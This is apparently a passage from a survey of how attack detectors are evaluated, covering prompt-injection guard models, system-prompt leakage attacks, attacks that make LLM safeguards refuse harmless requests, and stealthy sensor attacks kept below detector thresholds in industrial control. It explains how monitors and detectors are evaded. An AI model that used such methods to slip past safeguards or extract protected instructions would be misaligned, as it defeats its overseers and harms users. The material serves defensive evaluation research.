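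However, researchers can label a text "altered" only because they have the original. A moderator sees only the finished post, and an ordinary reviewer could easily have written "feel more fresh". Yoo and colleagues point out that some failed attacks are nearly identical to clean texts, so a low detection rate on them doesn't necessarily show that the attack is clever. No detector could reliably separate such texts, whichever label the researcher gives them. Researchers who report the share flagged in each of the three groups (90%, 5% and 60% in the middle row of the table) don't have to choose a label.

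### What false alarms cost

False alarms take up time that moderators could spend on real attacks. In the example with 2,000 texts, the detector raised 950 alarms before the alteration and 1,500 after it. If the moderators can check only 950 alarms, in random order, they find all 900 flagged attacks in the first case and about 570 in the second. The detector's recall is still 90%, but the share of attacks that moderators find has dropped to about 57%.

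Many security teams already have more alarms than they can handle. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) reports that a typical company's security centre may receive over 17,000 alerts a week, more than half of them considered false. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) studied security analysts' views and argue that easier-to-interpret alarms would reduce burnout. Attackers can exploit the overload. *Data Reduction in Intrusion Alert Correlation* (2008) describes attackers who flood a network's intrusion detector with fake intrusion attempts, partly to conceal a real one.

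A RedHerring attack creates more extra work when the attacker can send more texts. Suppose a site receives 10,000 posts a day and the attacker writes 100 of them. At the rates for FGWS and ALBERT on AG News, the attack would add about 50 false alarms to the 1,810 that moderators would get anyway, and they might not notice. If the detector flagged only 1% of ordinary posts but still flagged 68.5% of the attacker's, false alarms would rise from 100 to about 168. The attack is therefore a greater threat to a detector that people have good reason to trust. Limiting how much one sender can post would help, and *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013) proposes a similar measure for networks, which makes flooding take more effort as it grows.

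If a system blocks whatever the detector flags, a false alarm blocks a legitimate user. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) shows attacks that cause the safeguards on language models to reject harmless requests. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) does the same with harmless images and calls the result a denial of service. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) argues that the share of harmless traffic a safeguard blocks should count as a measure of availability. In its tests, one safeguard blocked 76% to 81% of harmless inputs chosen to be difficult.

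Defenders can also cause this harm. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), researchers retrained a detector on malicious web pages to protect two AI agents that operate a computer or browser. The attack success rate fell from around 90% to 0, but the false alarm rate on harmless pages rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one agent and 76.7% for the other.

### Two remedies

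Rusert retrained WDR on RedHerring texts from Rotten Tomatoes, this time not to flag them, and then attacked the new version. Retraining helped only slightly. The share of altered texts that WDR correctly left unflagged rose from 11.0% to 16.4% with RoBERTa, from 2.8% to 11.6% with ALBERT and from 4.0% to 12.4% with a third classifier, T5.

A simpler remedy, the confidence check, worked much better. It dismisses the detector's alarm if the classifier is very confident in its answer. Rusert reasons that attacks that change the label usually make the classifier less confident, whereas RedHerring is not designed to do so. On AG News, with the FGWS detector and a confidence limit of about 0.9, the check raised the share of RedHerring texts correctly passed from 34.9% to 82.6%, but lowered recall on PWWS attacks from 96.8% to 88.9%.

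F1 calculated from these figures rises from 0.74 to 0.86, assuming equal numbers of both kinds of text and counting RedHerring texts as clean. But the bypass rate more than tripled, from 3.2% to 11.1%, and every PWWS text in this test had fooled the classifier. For every 1,000 texts of each kind, the check prevents 477 false alarms and lets through 79 more successful attacks. It is worthwhile only if a missed attack does less than about six times as much harm as a false alarm.

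The check also creates a weakness, because an attacker can try to make the classifier confident in the wrong answer. Yoo and colleagues had already built attacks that keep altering a text until the classifier gives the wrong class a probability above 0.9. With the limit at 0.9, the check would dismiss every alarm on those texts. In the one case for which they give figures, the average number of queries to the classifier rose modestly, from 625 to 786 per text.

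## Prompt-injection detectors: two meanings of attack success, and misses of unequal severity

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction in that material so that the model will follow it. The injection is direct if the attacker types it into the prompt, and indirect if it is in an email, document or web page that the model processes for someone else. A common defence is a detector, often called a guard model, which estimates the probability that a text is an attack and blocks the text if that probability exceeds a set threshold.

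Recent papers use "attack success rate" both for how often an injection gets past the detector and for how often it makes the model follow the injected instructions. They also use the term for at least one other event.

### Three events with one name

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tests injections in documents that models process for industrial tasks such as customs classification. The injections succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials, an attack success rate (ASR) of 65.1%. The tests did not include a detector, so this ASR measures only the effect on the model's output.

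In *Seeing Is Not Screening*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2026) use attack success rate (ASR) in a different sense. They study agent skills, which are folders of instructions, scripts and other files that an AI agent loads to do a particular task. A scanner checks each skill before anyone installs it. ASR is the scanner's bypass rate, the share of malicious skills it accepts, so recall is exactly one minus ASR. This ASR doesn't measure whether an agent would act on the skill.

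Recall should equal one minus the average ASR, so each figure can be used to check the other. Seven scanners were each tested on four sets of 100 malicious skills. For six of them, the two reported figures agree. ExecScan, the scanner that Jia and colleagues propose, has an average ASR of 14%, which implies a recall of 86%, but its reported recall is 82%.

The ASR also leaves out false alarms, which were very common. The scanner HSS flagged 65% of malicious skills and 91% of benign ones. About two thirds of the test skills were malicious, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.80. ExecScan scored 0.84, and none of the other six scored above 0.65.

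*MGTEVAL* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for testing detectors of machine-written text. Its attack success rate (ASR) is the share of the detector's initially correct decisions that an attack flips, so texts the detector had already missed are excluded. The attacks alter only machine-written texts, and the detection threshold stays the same before and after the attack.

That exclusion matters when the detector is weak. On unaltered text, one detector had an accuracy of 56% and an F1 of 0.279. If the test held 100 texts of each kind, as the dataset's description suggests, the detector caught 17 of the machine-written ones. An attack that made it miss 10 of those 17 would have an ASR of 59%, but the bypass rate would be 93% if the detector still missed the other 83.

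An invented set of 100 injections illustrates the three definitions. The detector flags 80 of them in their original form. After the attacker alters all 100, the detector misses 40, including the 20 it missed before and 20 it had previously flagged. With the detector switched off, the model carries out 30 of the altered instructions.

| What counts as success | Count | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| The injection passes the detector | 40 of 100 | 40% |
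| The alteration flips a correct decision | 20 of 80 | 25% |
| The model carries out the instruction | 30 of 100 | 30% |

A model that obeyed fewer injected instructions would lower only the last rate, while a better detector could lower the first without changing the last. The joint success rate is a separate measure from all three, and here it could be anything from 0 to 30%, depending on how many of the 30 working injections are among the 40 that pass.

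### What counts as carrying out an instruction

Even papers that measure the model's behaviour can count attack success differently. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) reports 14,560 runs of an AI agent, judged in two ways. The two methods gave similar rates of full success, 5.6% and 5.3%, but when partial compliance also counted, the rates were 7.6% and 12.6%.

The ASR also depends on the number of attempts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, counts a case as a success if at least one attempt reaches the goal, and reports the first-attempt rate separately. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, allowing five attempts would raise the ASR to 41% against the same model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare this kind of mismatch to judging one medical treatment by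 two-year survival and another by three-year survival.

A detector's score can also depend on how many of the attacks worked. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested five methods that look for injections in a model's internal activity. They counted an attack as successful only if the response materially followed the injected instruction, and computed AUC separately for successful and failed attacks, each against the same 1,000 benign inputs. Two of the methods had almost the same overall AUC on the model Qwen3.6:

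| Method | AUC, all attacks | AUC, successful attacks | AUC, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.793 | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.691 |

PIShield learns to separate injected prompts from clean ones. Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention has shifted from the user's instruction. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection may be easy both for PIShield to detect and for the model to refuse.

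The overall figures match only because 40% of the attacks succeeded. If 80% had succeeded and the separate AUCs stayed the same, PIShield's overall AUC would be 0.69 and Attention Tracker's 0.90. The same pattern appeared on a second model, though both models are fairly small. The successful attacks may also differ from the failed ones in wording or length.

### Detection and leakage reported separately

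*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) avoids the ambiguity by not using a single success rate. In these attacks, the attacker tries to reconstruct the system prompt, the confidential instructions a developer gives a model, from the model's answers. An injection may help, but overriding the instructions is a different goal from extracting them.

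The AdvGuard paper reports the detector's recall, FPR and F1 on a stream of mixed queries. A separate test placed AdvGuard between the attacker and the model and measured how much of the system prompt leaked. Against Qwen 2.5, an attack called LeakAgent recovered the exact prompt 95% of the time with no defence and 1% of the time with AdvGuard. But ROUGE-L, a measure of overlapping wording, fell only from 0.94 to 0.52. Any two system prompts would overlap somewhat, but 0.52 is well above the 0.12 to 0.30 in the other tests of AdvGuard, which suggests a partial leak that the exact-recovery rate doesn't show.

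The leakage figures are also easier to trust than the F1 scores. Nayan and colleagues state that one query in ten was an attack. In one test against maths questions, they report an F1 of 0.98 for AdvGuard and 0.93 for a rival, LLM Guard, but the recall and false positive rates they report give both detectors an F1 of 0.87 at that mix.

### How confident the detector was when it missed

Recall treats all missed attacks alike, whether the detector nearly flagged them or scored them as almost certainly safe. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measures that difference. He tested three published detectors: ProtectAI-v2, and a larger and a smaller version of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, with 86 and 22 million parameters. For each one he chose the threshold that flagged 1% of benign standalone prompts, then kept it fixed for five sets of data:

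- Direct injections, from the same source as those benign prompts (263 attacks).
- Jailbreaks, which try to talk a model out of its safety rules (396 attacks).
- Indirect-harmful injections, which tell the model to insert scams or misinformation (60 attacks).
- Indirect-hijack injections, which change the form of the output, for example by having the model translate or encode it (150 attacks).
- Benign prompts containing words typical of injections, as a test for false alarms (339 prompts).

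Severity is the average confidence that a missed attack is benign:

S = (1/|M|) Σ (1 − pᵢ), summed over the missed attacks

Here M is the set of attacks that score below the threshold, |M| is their number, and pᵢ is the score of attack i. Suppose two detectors with a threshold of 0.5 each miss ten attacks. The first scores all its misses at 0.45, so its S is 0.55. The second scores all its misses at 0.01, so its S is 0.99. Staff who reviewed every text scoring between 0.3 and 0.5 would see all of the first detector's misses and none of the second's.

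The detectors that Biswas tested resemble the second one. Their bypass rates ranged from 1% to 97%, but S was between 0.990 and 0.999 wherever there were at least ten misses to average. He argues that sending uncertain cases to a person would not catch these attacks, because the detectors misclassify them with high confidence.

These are the results for indirect-hijack injections. The last row is for Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model that was asked whether each text contained an injection. The lowest possible S is calculated from the threshold.

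| Detector | Threshold | Bypass rate | S | Lowest possible S | FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.028 | 69.3% | 0.993 | 0.972 | 39.7% | 0.424 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger | 0.004 | 69.3% | 0.998 | 0.996 | 14.5% | 0.625 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | 0.021 | 96.7% | 0.996 | 0.979 | 2.7% | 0.585 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | not given | 80.5% | 1.000 | – | 0.1% | 0.909 |

ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 each missed 104 of the 150 attacks, but the severity (S) of their misses differed. The average missed attack scored about 0.007 on ProtectAI-v2 and 0.002 on Prompt-Guard-2. Part of that gap comes from the thresholds. A missed attack must score below the threshold t, so S can't fall below 1 − t, which is 0.996 for Prompt-Guard-2. Relative to the thresholds, ProtectAI-v2's misses are more severe, because their average score is about a quarter of its threshold, compared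 with about half for Prompt-Guard-2.

Jailbreaks give another such pair. The smaller Prompt-Guard-2 missed 8.3% of them with an S of 0.990, and the judge missed 8.1% with an S of 1.000. Differences in S this small would rarely change what an operator does, because a score of 0.01 looks as safe as a score of 0.

A second measure, attack-only calibration error, appears to separate ProtectAI-v2 from the larger Prompt-Guard-2 much more clearly. It is one minus the average score over all attacks, caught or missed, and on the hijack set it was 0.850 for ProtectAI-v2 and 0.997 for Prompt-Guard-2. These figures imply that the 46 attacks each detector caught had an average score of about 0.47 on ProtectAI-v2 and 0.005 on Prompt-Guard-2, so nearly all of the gap comes from caught attacks.

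Severity also doesn't show whether a detector could do better with another threshold. The judge has the highest S in the table, but it separates attacks from benign documents far better than the others. Its FPR is only 0.1%, so its operator could lower the threshold to catch more attacks. ProtectAI-v2 has the lowest S, but its AUC is below chance, and it flagged benign documents more often than attacks.

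### Why prevalence drops out

S is an average over missed attacks alone, so, like recall and FPR, it doesn't depend on prevalence at a fixed threshold. The usual calibration error does, because it groups inputs by score and compares the average score in each group with the share that were attacks. On indirect-harmful injections, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had a calibration error of 0.062 over all inputs and 0.907 over attacks alone. The test had 60 attacks and 778 benign documents, so even if every attack had scored 0, the attacks could have added at most 60/838, or 0.072, to the overall figure.

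Biswas considers the low overall error falsely reassuring, and it does provide little information about attacks. But the 0.907 is alarming only if you read the scores as probabilities. At the chosen threshold, the detector caught 47 of the 60 attacks.

### Severity is not harm

S uses only the detector's scores, so it has the same value whether the missed instructions do great damage or none. Biswas tested whether the 210 indirect injections worked by running them on two language models with no other defence. One model carried out 41% of them and the other 43%.

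For ProtectAI-v2 and the model with a 41% attack success rate (ASR), the ASR was 38% among missed attacks and 46% among caught ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The joint success rate was 26%, close to the 28% obtained by multiplying the ASR by the bypass rate. Multiplying the two introduces little error here because ProtectAI-v2, unlike some of the image detectors, missed working and failed attacks about equally often.

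Whether a model carries out an instruction also doesn't show how bad the result is. ProtectAI-v2 had an S of 0.992 on missed instructions to substitute emoji for text and 0.993 on missed instructions to insert a scam. The emoji instruction worked on every attempt with both models, more reliably than any other kind, so ranking attacks by ASR would make it the most serious in the set.

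## Industrial control: the damage possible within a false-alarm limit

An attacker who knows a detector's threshold may be able to stay just below it at all times. The detector then has no true positives, so its recall and F1 are both 0. F1 is 0 for every detector the attacker evades this way, even if one limits the attacker to a harmless change and another allows a change large enough to overflow a tank.

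Engineers who study attacks on industrial control systems, such as those that run waterworks and power stations, measure how much harm an attacker can do unnoticed, given how many false alarms the operators will tolerate. SR@N also fixes the false positive rate first, but it counts how many attacks on images succeed. In industrial control, the result is an amount of harm, because an attack can leave the water in a tank a centimetre too high or a metre too high.

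### Residual detectors

A controller reads sensors and sends commands to actuators, such as pumps and valves. A residual detector uses a model of the plant to predict each sensor reading from earlier readings and commands. The residual is the difference between the two:

r = measured value − predicted value

The detector raises an alarm if the size of the residual, |r|, exceeds a threshold.

Residuals are rarely zero even without an attack, because sensors are noisy and models are imperfect. Suppose one sensor's residuals are independent and Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ when there is no attack. The false alarm rate is the probability that a residual crosses the threshold at a given step without an attack. The average number of steps between false alarms is one divided by that rate.

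| Threshold | False alarm rate | Average steps between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28σ | 20% | 5 |
| 2σ | 4.6% | 22 |
| 2.58σ | 1% | 100 |
| 3σ | 0.27% | 370 |

An attacker who can rewrite the sensor reading and knows the model's prediction can choose the residual. If the threshold is 3σ, the attacker can report a value 2.99σ above the prediction at every step without causing an alarm. A threshold of 2σ limits this bias to just under 2σ, but the operators get a false alarm every 22 steps instead of 370. With one reading a minute, that is every 22 minutes instead of every six hours.

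Lowering the threshold restricts the attacker, but lowering it enough to halve the bias, from 2.58σ to about 1.28σ, produces 20 times as many false alarms.

### Accumulating the residuals

A hundred residuals in a row at 2.99σ would almost never happen by chance, but a detector that tests each residual separately does not notice the run. Engineers call such a detector stateless. A stateful detector also uses past residuals. The best-known example is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which keeps a running total S:

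S(next) = max(0, S + |r| − d)

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ, then resets S to 0. The allowance d must be larger than the average |r| in normal operation, which is 0.80σ for Gaussian noise. Otherwise S would keep growing and cause false alarms.

With d = σ, setting τ = 3.8σ gives one false alarm about every 370 steps by an approximate calculation, the same as the stateless detector with a threshold of 3σ. The attacker can make one change of up to d + τ, or 4.8σ. After a change of that size, S is at its limit, and any further residual above σ causes an alarm. The largest bias the attacker can sustain is therefore σ, compared with 3σ for the stateless detector at the same false alarm rate.

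Over 100 steps, the attacker can insert residuals totaling about 104σ with CUSUM and 300σ with the stateless detector. CUSUM is worse against a one-step attack, though, because it allows 4.8σ instead of 3σ. A smaller d would reduce the sustained bias further, but keeping the false alarm rate the same would then require a larger τ, which would allow a larger initial jump.

*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) gives a method for choosing τ to match a desired false alarm rate. The method uses the squared residual, scaled by the residual's normal variance, and combines several sensors into one number. In this version, the allowance has to exceed the number of sensors. The paper compares it with a stateless detector, the chi-squared detector, which applies a threshold to the same number at each step. With one sensor, the chi-squared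 detector is equivalent to the detector in the table above.

### Measuring harm against false alarms

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, turned this reasoning into a way of comparing detectors. They first show how an ordinary evaluation can mislead. In a room-sized water treatment plant, they attacked the stage that adds acid to control pH. A false high pH reading made the controller keep adding acid, and both a stateless detector and CUSUM caught the attack. Only CUSUM caught an attack on the acid pump. It also caught several random attacks, so a plot of its recall against false positive rate would have shown 100% detection.

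They then designed attacks to stay below the CUSUM threshold. With a more detailed linear model of the process than in the first test, the attacker still brought the pH below 5 within four minutes, which is acidic enough to damage the plant's filters and pipes. The earlier perfect score had shown only that the first attacks were easy to detect.

Their criticism applies to most measures of detection, including F1. A curve of recall against false positive rate uses the same attacks at every threshold, whereas a capable attacker would design a new attack for each threshold. Urbina and colleagues also surveyed earlier work on detectors that use physical models. Most of it used stateless tests, and researchers had no consistent metric or attacker model, so nobody could tell which detectors were better.

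Their alternative is a graph with two axes:

- The vertical axis is the largest deviation that an undetected attack can cause per unit of time, such as the fall in pH per minute. A designer can replace this with another measure of harm, such as spoiled product.
- The horizontal axis is the expected time between false alarms. Researchers estimate it by running the plant without attacks and dividing the length of the run by the number of alarms.

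Each threshold gives one point on a detector's curve. The detector with the lower curve is better because it allows less harm for the same number of false alarms.

Urbina and colleagues use the time between false alarms because a false-alarm rate can be hard to interpret. A rate of 0.1% means about 86 false alarms a day for a detector that decides every second, but less than one a month for one that decides every hour. A stateful detector may also wait for more data before deciding, so its decisions may not come at fixed intervals.

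They used the graph in four settings. The third column is an approximate reading of their plots.

| Setting | What the attacker alters | Longest time between false alarms | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acidity stage of the test plant | pH reading | 2 minutes | The most detailed nonlinear model allowed the least harm |
| Water tank in the test plant | Level reading | Almost 3 hours | CUSUM prevented an overflow |
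| Recorded data from a large US water utility | One signal | 17 minutes | CUSUM allowed less harm, as did predicting from two related signals |
| Simulated power grid | A generator's control signal | 6 minutes | CUSUM allowed less harm at all but the lowest thresholds |

The tank gives the clearest comparison of the stateless and CUSUM detectors. The attacker reports a level that rises more slowly than the real one, so the controller closes the inlet too late. The inlet closes at a reported level of 0.8 metres and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so the attacker needs the reported level to be 0.3 metres below the real one. The stateless detector prevented an overflow only at very low thresholds, which caused many false alarms. CUSUM prevented an overflow at a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes.

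That estimate comes from eight hours without an attack, so it rests on only about three false alarms. The other three comparisons cover intervals of minutes between false alarms, and few operators would accept an alarm every two minutes. CUSUM's advantage is consistent across the settings that compare it with a stateless test, and the theory explains it. But the size of that advantage is much less certain at false alarm rates a plant could use.

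The grid simulation also shows that the choice of harm measure can matter. With a controller that responds only to the current error, the attacker could hold the grid's frequency away from its normal 60 Hz. A controller that also responded to accumulated past errors brought the frequency back to 60 Hz, so the final deviation was zero. The temporary deviation could still be large, and a graph of final deviation would not show it. Urbina and colleagues note that a sudden change of more than 0.5 Hz can permanently damage equipment.

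### Zero-alarm and hidden attacks

The attacks described so far cause no alarms. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) calls these zero-alarm attacks and distinguishes them from hidden attacks, which cause alarms at the same rate as noise normally does.

A zero-alarm attack can be detected because the usual false alarms stop when it begins. The more frequent those alarms normally are, the sooner their absence becomes noticeable. If noise normally causes an alarm every 22 steps, a run of 65 steps without one has less than a 5% chance of happening naturally. If noise causes an alarm every 370 steps, the run has to last about 1,100 steps to be as unusual. With one reading a minute, that takes over 18 hours, and the damage may be done by then.

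A hidden attack avoids this clue and can also do more harm. The detector records that the residual crossed the threshold but not by how much, so the attacker can make the residuals that cause alarms as large as they like. For one sensor, a false alarm rate of 5% requires a threshold of 1.96σ, and a zero-alarm attack can hold a bias of almost 1.96σ. If the attacker instead uses a residual of 19.6σ on 5% of steps and stays just under the threshold on the rest, the average bias is 2.84σ, or 45% higher, and larger residuals would raise it without limit.

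An operator checking the size of the residuals would notice this at once, since noise would practically never produce a residual of 19.6σ. *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017), also by Murguia and Ruths, proposes additional detectors that check whether the mean and variance of the residuals have changed. If the mean must stay at 0 and the variance at σ², the residual can exceed 5σ on at most 4% of steps. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) notes that hidden attacks can cause arbitrarily large deviations unless the system has further detection methods.

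### Reachable sets as a measure of harm

A false residual harms a plant indirectly, by misleading the controller about the plant's state, and the result depends on how the plant responds. A reachable set describes the possible results as all the states an attacker could bring the system to while obeying a given limit, such as causing no alarms.

For a system with one variable, the calculation is short. Let e be the error in the controller's estimate of the true state. When the attacker chooses the residual, and leaving out noise, the error changes as follows:

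e(next) = F × e − L × r

F is the share of an error that remains after one step, and L is how strongly the controller corrects its estimate when a reading differs from the prediction. If F is between 0 and 1, L is positive and the attacker has to keep |r| below a limit B, the error can never exceed

L × B / (1 − F)

In an invented example with F = 0.9, L = 0.5 and B = 3σ, the limit is 15σ, so the reachable set runs from −15σ to 15σ. In a plant where errors fade faster, with F = 0.5, the limit is only 3σ. Both plants have the same detector, threshold and false alarm rate, but the possible error is five times as large in the first.

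CUSUM reduces the sustained error in the first plant from 15σ to 5σ. An attacker who saves the one large jump for the end can briefly reach 6.9σ. If F is greater than 1, the plant is unstable without correction, and even a small bias can make the error grow without limit.

With several variables, the reachable set is a region that researchers usually cannot calculate exactly. Hashemi and colleagues calculate an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions, that is certain to contain it. In their simulated two-variable system, the ellipses fitted the results of zero-alarm attacks fairly closely. Hidden attacks have no finite reachable set, so the researchers could draw an ellipse for them only by leaving out the residuals above the threshold.

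Designers can also use reachable sets to reduce the possible harm. Reducing L makes the set smaller because the controller gives false readings less weight, but with L at 0 the controller would ignore its sensors. *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* therefore looks for the smallest set that still keeps the effect of ordinary noise below a chosen limit. In its example, the correction for one variable fell from 1.16 to 0.13.

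*Grounds for Suspicion* (Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues, 2021) uses reachable sets while the plant is running. In its chemical reactor example, the gap between the real and reported liquid levels grows slowly. The reactor overflows 34 hours after the attack starts, and a chi-squared detector raises no alarm before the level becomes unsafe. The paper's system warns operators when an undetected attack could bring the plant from its current state to an unsafe one. This gives them time to check the plant and save data, though the warning isn't evidence of an attack.

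### The same approach applied to forecasters

Attacks on forecasters, such as INTARG, are usually limited in how much they can change each reading. Anand and Pappas (2026) argue in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* that a real attacker is more likely to face a limit on how detectable the attack is. They study Spacetime, a neural network built from equations like those control engineers use to describe how a plant's state changes.

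They define an attack as stealthy if it does not raise the detector's alarm rate above the normal false alarm rate. Their goal is a forecaster f that does as well as possible against the worst stealthy attack a:

minimise over f [ maximise over a ( average of ‖f(y + a) − actual values‖² ) ]

Here y is the true input, and the double bars mean the overall size of the forecast error. The designer chooses the forecaster first, and the attacker then responds to it. Taken literally, the definition of stealth allows hidden attacks, so the worst error may have no limit. But in the experiments, the attack algorithm stops before the detector's score crosses the threshold, so these are zero-alarm attacks.

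Anand and Pappas approximate a solution by adversarial training, using PGD attacks on a forecaster already trained on clean data. They tested this by forecasting one customer's hourly electricity use 12 hours ahead. They used two detectors: an autoencoder, which flags inputs it reconstructs badly, as USAD does, and a detector that flags large forecast errors. A third forecaster was trained against attacks with a fixed size limit and no detector.

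| What limits the attack | False alarms | Clean MAE | MAE under attack | Attack size | MAE per unit of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 4–5 a month | 46.36 | 224.86 | 634.49 | 0.35 |
| Forecast-error detector | 2–3 a year | 46.20 | 107.87 | 236.09 | 0.46 |
| Fixed size limit | – | 46.35 | 153.91 | 397.04 | 0.39 |

The paper reports that training against detector-limited attacks can reduce the error under attack by up to 10%. This figure is the drop in error per unit of attack size, from 0.39 to 0.35, and the unrounded values give about 9%. Without dividing by attack size, the error was 46% higher with the autoencoder than with the fixed limit, because the attacks were larger.

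Dividing by attack size is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own argument that detectability is what limits an attacker. The forecast-error detector looks better than the autoencoder when judged by harm and false alarms, as Urbina and colleagues propose. It allowed less than half the error and raised roughly one twentieth as many false alarms. Anand and Pappas prefer the autoencoder because its error per unit of attack is lower. The comparison is uncertain because it uses only 50 test inputs and PGD may not have found the worst attacks.

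On three other datasets, the forecaster's error under attacks of equal size fell after adversarial training, by 5% for road traffic, 16% for river flow and 3% for US births. For river flow, however, the error without an attack fell even more, from 10.62 to 7.35, so the attack added nearly twice as much error after training (2.75) as before (1.44).

Anand and Pappas also describe a model-free attack, which works without access to the forecaster. The attacker scales the input, which scales the forecast by a predictable amount because Spacetime responds almost proportionally to small changes. If the original forecast is accurate, the attacker can make the new forecast wrong by almost exactly the forecast-error detector's threshold.

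According to the paper, the model-free attack causes at least 33% more error than PGD with a small step size. On the three additional datasets, it caused 1.4 to 3.8 times as much error as PGD. But PGD was sometimes a very weak baseline. On US births, PGD raised the error only from 379.1 to 379.5, while the model-free attack raised it to 922.4. The model-free attacker also needs to know the threshold and the actual future values, which a real attacker would have to estimate.

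### What the bounds assume

The attackers in these studies are unusually capable. Hashemi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the plant and the detector perfectly and can read and change every sensor measurement at every step. They compare planning for such an attacker to designing a building for a once-in-a-thousand-years earthquake. A weaker attacker would probably do less harm, so a company that bases its defences on this damage limit may spend too much.

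Some attackers could do more damage than these limits suggest. Urbina and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls all the sensors and actuators can move the plant to any state while reporting exactly the readings the model predicts. The residuals then look normal, so changing the threshold doesn't help detect the attack.

The limits also depend on the model of the plant. A poor model makes larger errors in normal operation, so the operator has to set a higher threshold, and the attacker can cause larger deviations without being detected. In the grid simulation, a model that predicted frequency only from past frequency allowed about ten times as much deviation as one that also used the control commands. The table of thresholds also assumes Gaussian noise. If large residuals are more common than a Gaussian distribution predicts, a 3σ threshold will give false alarms more often than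 once every 370 steps.

Each limit applies to only one detector. A steady bias of 2.99σ never crosses a stateless threshold of 3σ, but the CUSUM detector in the earlier example would raise an alarm at the second step. An initial jump of 4.8σ evades CUSUM but triggers the stateless detector. Running both would detect both attacks, but could double the false alarms to one every 185 steps unless the operator raised the thresholds. An attacker who knew about both detectors could still hold a bias of σ indefinitely.

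## How to report damage and detection together

A table with one error figure and one F1 score doesn't show how much damage an attack does before a detector catches it. Researchers could show this by reporting:

1. The error with and without the attack on the same inputs, and again over the whole series. For a classifier, these would be the ASR and the accuracy on clean inputs.
2. The number of attacked inputs with each of the four outcomes (harmful or harmless, flagged or unflagged), and how much added error counts as harmful.
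3. Recall at two or more stated FPRs, such as 1% and 5%, using thresholds set on separate clean data, and the FPR those thresholds produced in the test.
4. The joint success rate at each FPR or, for a forecaster, the undetected damage, which is the error added by unflagged attacks.
5. The prevalence of attacks in the test, and precision at the prevalences an operator is likely to face.
6. F1 only beside its flag-everything baseline.
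7. Recall on a positive control.
8. What the attacker knew about the detector, and whether the attack was adaptive.
9. A curve of damage against recall as the attack gets stronger.
10. What happens when the detector raises an alarm.

### Published guidance

Several of these items come from existing advice. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends reporting accuracy on clean inputs and, for defences that reject inputs, a curve showing how the rejection threshold affects that accuracy. It also recommends counting a defence as having failed on an input if any of the attacks succeeds, because one attack can be much more successful than another, as in the retest of the image detector DLA.

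Attacked and clean inputs should come from the same source. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) tested a malware detector on harmless Android apps from Google's store and malicious apps from Chinese stores. When they took both kinds of app from Google's store, recall fell from 0.964 to 0.846, while accuracy fell only from 0.994 to 0.980. One of the detector's five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store, so the detector had partly learned to recognise the store.

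Arp and colleagues also warn that setting thresholds on the test data makes results look too good. *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023) describes a simple alternative, which is to set thresholds using only the scores of clean inputs. The evaluation should still report the FPR measured on the test data, because the clean inputs there may differ from those used to set the thresholds.

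*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) recommends reporting at least the TPR at an FPR of 1%, because a detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful or useless. On a balanced test set, such a detector could have a TPR of 20% with no false positives, or a TPR of 90% with an FPR of 70%.

Research on membership inference uses much lower FPRs. In these attacks, the attacker uses a detector to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) recommends reporting the TPR at an FPR such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with the whole curve on a logarithmic scale. One older attack had a TPR of 0 at an FPR of 0.1%. A detector that checks a meter every minute would raise about 14 false alarms a day at an FPR of 1%, and about 10 a week at 0.1%.

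The same paper notes that readers can convert precision and recall into TPR and FPR if they know the prevalence. With prevalence p, the conversion is

FPR = recall × [(1 − precision) / precision] × [p / (1 − p)]

Without p, a reader can't recover the FPR from an older paper that gives only precision and recall.

Arp and colleagues recommend precision and recall when attacks are rare, but suggest the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) when the test contains too many attacks. MCC measures the correlation between the detector's flags and the true labels. It uses all four counts, but also depends on prevalence. For a detector with 90% recall and a 5% FPR, MCC is 0.85 when half the inputs are attacks and 0.12 when one in 1,000 is.

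Researchers often don't follow this advice, although it isn't new. Arp and colleagues found that more than half of 30 papers from leading security conferences used unsuitable performance measures, at least in part. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends reading Arp and colleagues' list of mistakes before designing an experiment.

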